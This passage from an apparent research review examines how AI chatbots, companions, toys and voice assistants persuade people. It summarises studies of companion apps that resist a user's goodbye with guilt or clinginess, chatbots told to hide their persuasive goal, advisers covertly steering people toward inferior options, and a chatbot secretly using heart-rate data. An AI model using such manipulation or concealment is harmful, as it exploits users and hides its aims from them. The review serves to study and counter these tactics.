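People who read the recommendation recognized it as persuasion more than those who heard it from a phone, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Yet the readers were also the most willing to follow it, significantly more than people who heard it from a smart speaker. If recognizing persuasion determined how much people resisted it, the readers would have been the least willing.

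Unease about the device may explain more. People in the smart speaker group worried most about security, such as someone hacking the assistant or listening to them. These worries could make them reluctant to follow its advice even if they never thought about who paid for it.

Half of the participants in each group received the recommendation from "Charlie" and the other half from an assistant without a name. The name improved attitudes to the brand (4.44 versus 4.11) and made people less worried about their freedom of choice (3.48 versus 4.02). Their recognition of the persuasion (persuasion knowledge) was slightly higher with the name (5.47 versus 5.19), but this difference was not statistically significant. A small humanlike cue such as a name may therefore lower resistance without making people less likely to recognize persuasion.

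All of these persuasion knowledge scores were above 5, so people in every group tended to agree that the message was advertising. The questions may have prompted some of that suspicion. Participants only imagined the conversation, which could explain why the result differs from Ischen's, where people used a working assistant.

### How good the voice is

Text may have done so well in these studies because the voices were clumsy. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) tested a voice assistant that adapted its prosody (features such as intonation and rhythm) to what the user already knew. It was more persuasive than a text assistant, apparently because it seemed more humanlike and personal. Different kinds of voice can thus have different effects, and results from the synthetic voices of 2020 may be a poor guide to the effects of those of late 2026.

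A more personal voice is not always more persuasive, however. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes an experiment in which people resisted a voice assistant's persuasion more when its personality was similar to their own. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks that people process a message from a similar voice more carefully, and so notice its persuasive angle. As in Ischen's finding on effort, closer attention seems to have helped people defend themselves.

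### Studies that found no difference

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and a talking avatar for agents that played the participant 30 years in the future, using details of the participant's life. The 92 participants rated these agents about equally for trust and persuasiveness, and a neutral voice agent in a fourth group did not differ significantly on these ratings either.

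This result conflicts less with the beluga study than it seems to. Each group had only 23 people, so a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the threshold in the beluga study. The text version also showed a face, an aged portrait of the participant. And the ratings measured how persuasive an agent seemed, not whether it changed anyone's choices.

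The format did seem to influence what people talked about. In the text conversations, 52.6 percent of messages concerned careers, business and advice, while reflections on life and the future were the most common theme with the avatar (31.1 percent) and the voice (26.0 percent). An agent that draws people into personal subjects may learn more that it could later use to persuade them, even if a single session shows no difference in persuasion.

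Other experiments show that spoken AI can persuade, but not whether speech is more persuasive than text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), text and audio conversations with GPT-5 both moved people's beliefs more than conversations about an unrelated topic did. The audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript, so the study is a poor test of voice alone.

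In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The experiment included 616 people, some of whom only recorded their own views. The model shifted opinions toward whichever side it was told to maintain, and in a pro-feminist direction when it was not told to take a side. The experiment had no text group, and Frantzi and colleagues note that few studies compare voice with text.

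They also examined sycophancy, defined here as protecting the user's feelings and avoiding real challenge. It affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. The model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, which left few non-sycophantic ones for comparison, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that a likable agent lowers resistance.

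Developers have also tested how persuasive AI voices are. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, focused on the model's speech. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it reports a study of political opinions with more than 3,800 people, in which AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human ones. This comparison shows whether the model is more persuasive than a person, but not whether the same words would have been safer or more dangerous as text.

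### When a humanlike form might raise suspicion

A humanlike form may draw attention to the role an agent plays, which would reconcile the beluga and robot results. If the role has an obvious motive to sell, a more humanlike agent should make that motive easier to think of. If the agent seems to be a helper, a witness or a peer, the same form may make the appeal more engaging without giving people a reason for suspicion.

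Suppose the company that makes the running shoes creates a talking avatar and uses it in its online store and in the runner's training app. In the store, the avatar looks like a shop assistant, and she expects it to recommend the company's shoes. In the app, it looks like a coach, and she may be less guarded, although the same company pays for both.

This explanation fits the main results, but so do others. The robots worked in sales, while the avatars promoted a public cause that many participants probably supported, so the motive might matter more than the role. The studies also measured different things. Lee and Yi found a loss of sincerity, while Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found a change in choices.

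The quality of the agent could matter independently of its role. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which a mismatch between a realistic face and an unrealistic voice undermined trust, so a clumsy avatar might arouse suspicion even in the role of a coach. People's resistance to the voice assistant with a matching personality is harder to explain by role, since the assistant was not a salesclerk.

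Five experiments support the first half of the proposal, that a humanlike form can make a seller seem less sincere. There is almost no evidence for the second half, that it makes people less likely to recognize persuasion by a helper. Voorveld and Araujo found lower recognition with a voice on a phone, but not significantly lower with a smart speaker, and Ischen found no overall difference in recognition between voice and text. When humanlike features did increase persuasion, as the name Charlie did, recognition did not fall.

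A direct test would use the shoe company's avatar in both roles with the same script, add a text version of each, and measure both recognition and choices. If the role matters, the avatar should raise recognition more in the store than in the training app. If the avatar sells more shoes than text in both places without changing recognition, the better explanation would be that a face and a voice strengthen the appeal. In that case, a label identifying the sponsor might do little to weaken it.

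## Companion apps, virtual pets and talking toys

Companion apps present an AI agent as a friend or romantic partner, and few people expect a friend to sell them something. But the apps' makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. An obvious time to influence users is when they say goodbye.

### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three collections, and were more common in longer conversations.

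The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies per app. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59.0 percent for PolyBuzz.

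This figure depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which human friends also say. Without that category, the share would be about a quarter. The audit also doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from the models' training.

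To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then told participants to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages:

- **Fear of missing out:** Jessie wanted to say "one more thing" first.
- **Physical restraint:** Jessie described grabbing the user's arm and refused to let them go.
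- **Pressure to respond:** Jessie asked whether the user was really leaving without answering.
- **Premature exit:** Jessie said they had only just started to get to know each other.
- **Emotional neglect:** Jessie claimed to exist only for the user and begged them to stay.

Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics significantly increased how long they chatted and how many messages they sent. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in a short exchange with an invented app. They rated on 100-point scales how likely they were to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. An asterisk marks ratings significantly higher than those for the neutral goodbye.

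| Reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 73.8* | 67.3* |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60.2* | 52.0* |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
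| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70.0* | 62.1* |

The paper's figure for the rise in engagement, up to 14 times, counts messages, and people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. Measured in time, the most effective tactic added 82 seconds. Part of the effect comes from how the message is worded, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply. Participants also had not decided to leave on their own, so they may have been easier to keep than users who had somewhere to go.

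People sometimes stayed longer even though the tactic had not persuaded them. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 75 percent of these participants repeated that they were leaving, 43 percent were polite about it, and 15 percent objected or expressed discomfort. Anger statistically accounted for some of the extra messages but not for the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short replies. A user who objects angrily is resisting the chatbot, but her messages still add to the app's engagement figures.

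The effect does not seem to require friendship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat. The message made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who got a neutral goodbye.

### What people recognized and resented

Readers rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, which suggests that the friendly role did not hide the persuasion. They resented the needy and coercive messages most, but the fear-of-missing-out message caused no significant backlash on any measure. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people don't notice such subtle tactics, but the ratings in their study suggest that people noticed this one and did not much mind it.

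Whether people recognized and resented a tactic did not determine how well it worked, either. Physical restraint provoked the strongest backlash, but it kept people in the live chat longer than any tactic except fear of missing out.

This evidence has three weaknesses. The people who rated the messages were reading someone else's conversation and answering a question about manipulation, so they were more like Campbell and Kirmani's observers than like busy targets. The researchers did not ask participants in the live chats whether they had noticed any manipulation. Some clearly had, because after the first experiment participants on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" unprompted, but people who post about a study are not typical of its participants.

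The neutral reply in the reading experiment ("Okay. That's all for now") was also colder than the one in the live chat. This may have made more people want to quit the app after the neutral goodbye, and so hidden a mild backlash against the fear-of-missing-out message.

Finally, every participant dealt with a companion. The results show that people can notice blatant pressure from a companion, but not whether the role of friend makes pressure harder to notice. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same messages from a companion and from another kind of agent, such as a shopping assistant.

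### Suspecting the company and believing the companion

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but she also came to feel that he needed her company, perhaps more than she needed his.

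She had persuasion knowledge about the company, but it did not determine how she felt about the character. A friendly role may therefore persuade people less by hiding the commercial motive than by also giving them a more sympathetic explanation for the character's behavior. A shopper who recognizes a salesclerk's commercial motive does not have that second explanation.

Other users were less forgiving. One user's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up, and she told the researchers that she was now scared to try another AI relationship. These accounts show that both reactions occur, but not how common they are, because the group was small and recruited partly through online forums.

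Many companion apps are partly games. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five widely used apps as they stood in November 2025. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave daily rewards and tracked the user's relationship with a character in levels, which unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Replika showed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar reacted happily when the user bought things for it. When a tester said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, the character in Nomi asked them not to go and said it valued their friendship.

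Rauh and colleagues stress that these replies were single messages and not a systematic test. They also found reviews in which users complained about unclear prices and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Some users evidently recognize commercial tactics on a payment screen, but the reviews do not show whether they also recognize such tactics in a character's affectionate messages.

### Virtual pets that look sad

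Unlike the talking beluga whale, a virtual pet can prompt people to act without speaking. Sumi and Osawa (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, gave 16 students a headset that showed a virtual dog, cat or horse on the floor of the real room. The animals tried to get the students to throw away trash, feed the animal or stop using their phone.

Each student met seven versions. Each of the three animals appeared once with movements typical of its species and once with movements common to all three. In these six versions, the animal looked at the student, made a sound and appeared sad or needy. For the trash and feeding tasks, it also walked to the relevant place and looked back and forth between objects, such as the food and the dish. The seventh version was a dog that only barked.

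After each encounter, the students answered whether the animal had seemed to want them to do the task.

| | Barking dog | Expressive animals |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the trash request | 18.8% | 87.5% to 100% |
| Understood the feeding request | 18.8% | 56.3% to 100% |
| Fed the animal | 0% | 50.0% to 62.5% |

The differences in the table between the barking dog and each expressive version were statistically significant. No single comparison of students' actual behavior was significant for throwing away trash, and the phone task showed no differences. Movements typical of the species had no consistent advantage over the shared ones.

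In this experiment, recognition and persuasion rose together. People have to understand what a silent animal wants before they can grant its wish. Understanding the request also provoked little resistance, since average reactance was between 1.8 and 2.9 on a seven-point scale in every condition.

But the students only had to recognize what the animal seemed to want. Sumi and Osawa did not ask them who might have designed the animal or what the designer stood to gain. The requests were harmless, and the students knew they would meet agents meant to support behavior, so they had little reason to resist. They might have reacted differently if the virtual food had cost real money.

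It is also unclear how much the displayed emotion mattered. The barking dog lacked both the sad expression and the movements that pointed to the food, so either could explain the difference. When students explained why they had fed an animal, 22 of 53 comments mentioned emotion or empathy and 11 mentioned its gaze or movement. This suggests that emotion contributed, but people can be wrong about why they did something. With only 16 students, the percentages are imprecise.

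### The same facts as a chat and as a game

The closest thing to a direct test of playful framing is an experiment by Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*. They randomly assigned each of 43 participants, most of them young adults, to an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. A language model wrote the text for all three. Each version promoted recycling or public transit with the same five arguments and supporting facts. In the transit game, for example, the player prepared for a city's vote on transportation and met characters who mentioned the facts.

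| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing the arguments were (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.27 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.53 |
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |

The only clear effect, in the last row, is that the chatbot made the topic seem more important than either the essay or the game did. Those two did not differ significantly. The formats also had no significant effect on what people intended to do. Several players found the story unrealistic, which may have made its facts less credible.

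The game therefore gave the agent no persuasive advantage, but the experiment is a weak test of whether play aids persuasion. With about 14 people per format, it could have missed moderate effects. The game also used more than three times as many words as the chat and was less enjoyable, so the experiment hardly tested whether people transfer their liking for a game to its message. Alavi and colleagues also relied on asking people how much their attitudes had changed, which may miss influence that people do not notice.

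They did not measure whether people recognized the attempt to persuade them. The studies of companions and pets also do not show whether a playful frame affects this recognition, because none compared a playful agent with a plain one making the same appeal.

Advergame players show lower persuasion knowledge, but that finding does not fill this gap. An advergame hides a brand in a task, while a playful agent talks and users can question it. If the runner's training chatbot were presented as a cartoon dog, she could still ask it why it kept mentioning one brand of shoe.

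However, she might not question the agent. Players in the text game wrote about 3 words per turn, compared with 22 in the chat, mostly because they picked from a list of actions. A character may also answer with more fiction. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed asked her companion how he knew about a restaurant he had recommended, and he replied that he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the answer was invented, but it still made her feel less lonely. A playful agent could make users more or less likely than an advergame to recognize persuasion, depending on whether they question the agent and whether it answers honestly.

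### Talking toys

In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published tests of four children's toys with built-in chatbots. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. According to a passage quoted by the blog FlowingData, two of the toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving, much like the companion apps. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* adds that some of the toys talked about sexual topics or where to find matches and knives, and that FoloToy later withdrew its bear.

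Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, judged 27 percent of the outputs in its own toy tests inappropriate for children. It also criticized toys that encourage attachment and then charge for continued access, for example by limiting free use to 30 hours a month. Moneywise reports that three of the toys PIRG tested had or planned to introduce a paid monthly subscription. A toy that objects to a goodbye may therefore serve its maker's interests, although the tests do not show that any company designed its toy to object for that reason.

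These tests recorded what toys said to testers but did not measure how children responded. The warning in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that AI toys create "false trust and friendship" is a claim by advocates, not an experimental result. PIRG acknowledged that it may take a while to learn which features would make the toys safe. In a follow-up report covered by The National (2025), it noted that chatbots could support children's learning.

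Children may be less likely than adults to recognize persuasion. Common Sense Media argues that children aged 5 and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, and that even older children who understand what AI is may become attached to it. Labels on sponsored content also did little to help children and adolescents recognize it. But a child whose toy tells them not to leave may simply put it down. To find out, researchers would have to watch children play with toys that object when they say goodbye and toys that don't, then ask the children what they thought the toy wanted and why.

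Even without such studies, many parents are interested in AI toys. In a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, reported in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), 49 percent had bought an AI toy or were considering one.

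## Chatbots that hide their purpose

While a toy that tells a child not to leave is persuading openly, a chatbot can also promote a view while appearing neutral. Hiding the persuasion could make it stronger, because people can't resist an attempt they don't know about, but the evidence is mixed. In research on forewarning, people changed their minds less after a warning. In the e-book study, however, the models persuaded fewer people when they also had to keep them from noticing the persuasion.

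### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a field experiment on covert persuasion. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing this aim. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

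| Chatbot during the eight weeks | Afterwards | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly persuasive | – | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Unmodified | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |
| Unmodified | – | Comparison group | Comparison group |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion was a twentieth to a tenth as effective as one open conversation, depending on the measure. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.09 standard deviations, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial views. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

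Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. They conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to such conversations, probably overstate the risk to democracies. The experiment supports this conclusion for an operator who slants an everyday chatbot on one policy, but it does not show that concealment itself weakens persuasion.

### Concealment, dose and attention

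The open group had a whole conversation about the policy, while the covert group saw the arguments only when the topic came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may rarely mention economic policy. The average effect does not show how often the topic came up, which makes it hard to interpret.

If only one in ten people in the covert group ever discussed the policy with the chatbot, and the rest were unaffected, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did (0.034 ÷ 0.1), almost as much as in the open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that the covert arguments had almost no effect.

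The groups also differed in how much attention users paid to the arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. The open conversation was about the policy, but in the covert group a counterargument might have appeared in the middle of an answer about something else, where a user could skim past it. A user who missed the counterargument would keep her view without having resisted it.

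Timing may also explain part of the gap if the researchers measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, since some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time of measurement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. At that rate, the effect of the open conversation would fall from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations, which is still about four times the covert effect.

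The average also does not show whether users noticed the chatbot's slant. If many did and silently argued back, the small effect would suggest resistance to poorly hidden persuasion. If nobody noticed, the arguments had little effect even without that resistance. A fourth group could help isolate the effect of concealment. Its chatbot would make the same arguments at the same moments, but users would know from the start that it had instructions to argue against them.

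### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave every participant the same chatbot to keep the persuasive treatment constant. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with it for two to six turns. The researchers chose issues on which an earlier study had found relatively strong persuasion. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a set position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.

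Only the notice on the survey page varied. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The third group saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
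| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Revealing the chatbot's instructions cut persuasion roughly in half, by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Hiding the purpose therefore helped the chatbot when the amount of attempted persuasion was held constant.

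The benefit of complete secrecy could be even larger, because all participants read that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Even the group without a notice therefore had a hint of the chatbot's purpose.

People who saw the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than those who saw only the AI label. They also reported more counterarguing but were not significantly angrier. This fits the forewarning research, in which counterarguing is a more likely explanation of resistance than reactance is. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these responses after measuring attitudes, so they cannot establish that counterarguing caused the resistance.

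The notice also revealed several things at once, including the chatbot's goal and the order to conceal it. Some participants may have minded the order more than the goal. If so, persuasion might fall less when an operator discloses the same goal but has not ordered the chatbot to conceal it.

An experiment on conspiracy theories found a smaller difference, if any. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people talk with GPT-4, which argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version and by 9.1 points among 132 people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. Still, the researchers estimate a probability of at least 97 percent that the effect in the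 warned group was at least half as large as the standard effect.

Evidence mattered much more. When instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, the model reduced belief by only 3.8 points. People who know that an AI is meant to change their minds may still find its evidence convincing. But the chatbot in the UK experiment also relied on facts, so this doesn't explain why disclosure reduced its effect so much. The two experiments covered different topics, and the warning in the conspiracy experiment mentioned the intent to persuade but no order to hide it.

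### Hidden goals in advice that people ask for

Covert persuasion can be powerful when the user wants to discuss the choice the operator hopes to influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a 233-person experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. Participants rated four options in a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best.

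One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same goal and a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with a hidden goal raised the odds that people preferred the inferior option roughly fivefold to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful.

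None of the advisers disclosed a goal of promoting the inferior option, so the experiment can't show how much the secrecy contributed to the effect. It does show that an adviser with a hidden goal can have more than a small effect. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may check advice more carefully when the result affects them.

Noticing the steering does not always stop it, either. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot that favored one book changed the choices of 36 percent of participants. About 61 percent of participants correctly guessed that it was steering them, and the steering still had a clear effect on those who also identified the favored book. As in the later e-book study, some of these people may have noticed only when the researchers asked.

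### A chatbot that reads the user's pulse

An operator can be open about what a chatbot argues for and still hide what data it has about the user. For example, the runner's watch could send her heart rate to the training chatbot during a conversation about shoes. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size.

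Each participant had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot had no avatar and argued against an opinion the participant held, on a topic such as education or social media. In two conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither.

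Participants first had two conversations with the chatbot, one with sensing and one without, in varying order, and did not know about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had another conversation of each kind.

Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the ratings fell and the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant.

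Attitudes followed a different pattern. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position 53 percent of the time with sensing and 26 percent without it. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. There was no clear sign that the disclosure changed this difference, or that people moved less overall after it. One participant knew about the sensing but said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

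The results suggest that the disclosure lowered people's opinion of the chatbot without protecting them from its influence, but the experiment, with 24 people, was too small to establish this. It could have missed even a substantial reduction in the chatbot's effect on attitudes, and its estimate for the ratings is also imprecise.

The fixed order also makes the effect of the disclosure hard to isolate. People cannot forget that a chatbot is reading their pulse, so the disclosure always came halfway through, after two debates in a headset. Participants might have rated a third debate less favorably anyway. Average ratings, adjusted for sensing, fell from 3.24 in the second conversation to 1.96 in the third. Such an abrupt drop fits an effect of the disclosure better than gradual fatigue, but anything else that changed at the midpoint could have contributed. Wei and colleagues recommend telling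 only some participants, which would separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the order.

It is also unclear why the version with sensing was more persuasive. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every reply when the model had the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15 percent when it had the instructions alone. The measurements therefore affected the replies, but the model may not have read anyone's emotions correctly.

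The chatbot's replies contained a question mark 68 percent of the time with sensing on and 92 percent with it off. A chatbot that makes statements instead of asking questions might seem more persuasive even if the pulse data came from someone else. Researchers could test this by secretly giving the model another person's measurements while keeping its instructions the same.

The headset experiment concealed a method of persuasion, whereas the field experiment concealed the intent to persuade. Participants in the headset knew from the start that the chatbot disagreed with them, and they could argue back. They did not know that it might be adjusting its replies to their bodies.

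### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The small effect in the field experiment fits a wider argument that AI persuades people in studies but not in ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that the best models out-argue expert humans in experiments, but finds no sign of such persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this and lost heavily, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

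Some campaigns also used AI to text voters. Tadepalli cites a CBS News report, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, on one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the exchange for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

The proposed explanation is that people in an experiment have agreed to read long, detailed replies, while a voter can ignore a text message. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part of the task, and argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

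The texting figures support this explanation better than the election results do, because they directly measure how few people enter a conversation, although they don't show whether those who did changed their minds. A party can lose an election for many reasons, and a four-point polling error would hide a one-point gain from its advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also static messages, and in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static messages, depending on the model.

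Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. These operations again failed to reach an audience, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if the audience were already there.

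One reply is that AI persuasion in experiments also affects what people do. In a series of experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior. These results are evidence against the suspicion that participants only say they have changed their minds. The argument about attention still stands, because the participants had agreed to talk with an AI.

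Chen and colleagues combined survey experiments with a simulated campaign that also had to reach its voters. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a newer study of 19,145 people, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But any saving from AI depends on how many people are willing to talk, and a reply rate of 1.7 percent could easily erase it.

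Attempts to persuade a few well-chosen people would also not show up in election results. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists reports of state-linked actors using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model used social engineering to try to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute cautions that these examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

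Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView invite others to challenge their opinions. Anonymous researchers had AI accounts join these debates without disclosing that they were AI, and stopped after an ethical backlash. Because users had asked for counterarguments, the accounts did not have to compete for attention as a campaign text does. *How Far Did They Go?* analyzes the comments, including how the accounts presented their identities and signaled authority, but this analysis alone cannot show how many people they persuaded.

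A runner who asks a chatbot which shoes to buy wants to read the answer, and she raises the subject just when a seller would most like to influence her. The field experiment is good evidence that political arguments slipped into everyday chats have little average effect over eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of advice on shoes, medicines or loans from a chatbot with a hidden sponsor.

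Even a very small political effect could matter if the company behind a popular chatbot used covert arguments widely, because it already has its users' attention. If those arguments shifted opinion by one percentage point, they would change the answers of 500,000 out of 50 million users. The estimate of the effect is too imprecise to tell whether the true number would be close to that or close to zero.

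## Warnings and training for people who talk to chatbots

If an interface can weaken people's defenses against persuasion, it might also be able to strengthen them. The runner could install a monitor that alerts her when her training chatbot starts promoting a shoe, or she could take a short course on how chatbots persuade people.

### A dog that barks at manipulative messages

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that appears as an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate AI model reads each exchange, and the dog barks when the model detects manipulation.

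In their experiment, 150 US adults each had two conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They planned a week in Paris, then researched the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to be helpful in 18 of its 28 messages and manipulative in the other ten. It used five tactics, each once per conversation:

- **Flattery:** It complimented the user's taste before making a suggestion.
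- **Brand bias:** It called one hotel "a boutique gem" and gave its rival one plain sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower ratings.
- **Invented experience:** It claimed, for example, to remember the smell of the bread.
- **Sneaking:** It introduced a topic the user had not raised as if it followed from the question.
- **Harmful advice:** It suggested, for example, including client names in the presentation.

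After each of these messages, participants accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion or chose between two named options. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative. Of the five groups of 30 people, two read about the tactics beforehand and two saw warnings during the chat. Each warning included the suspected tactic and a question inviting the user to reconsider, but no verdict.

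| Protection | Followed manipulative suggestions | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7%* | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning, marked with an asterisk, had a statistically significant effect compared with no protection. It reduced compliance by 18 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 8 to 28 points, calculated from the reported standard deviations). It did not perform significantly better than the other three kinds of protection, so the experiment does not show that it is the best.

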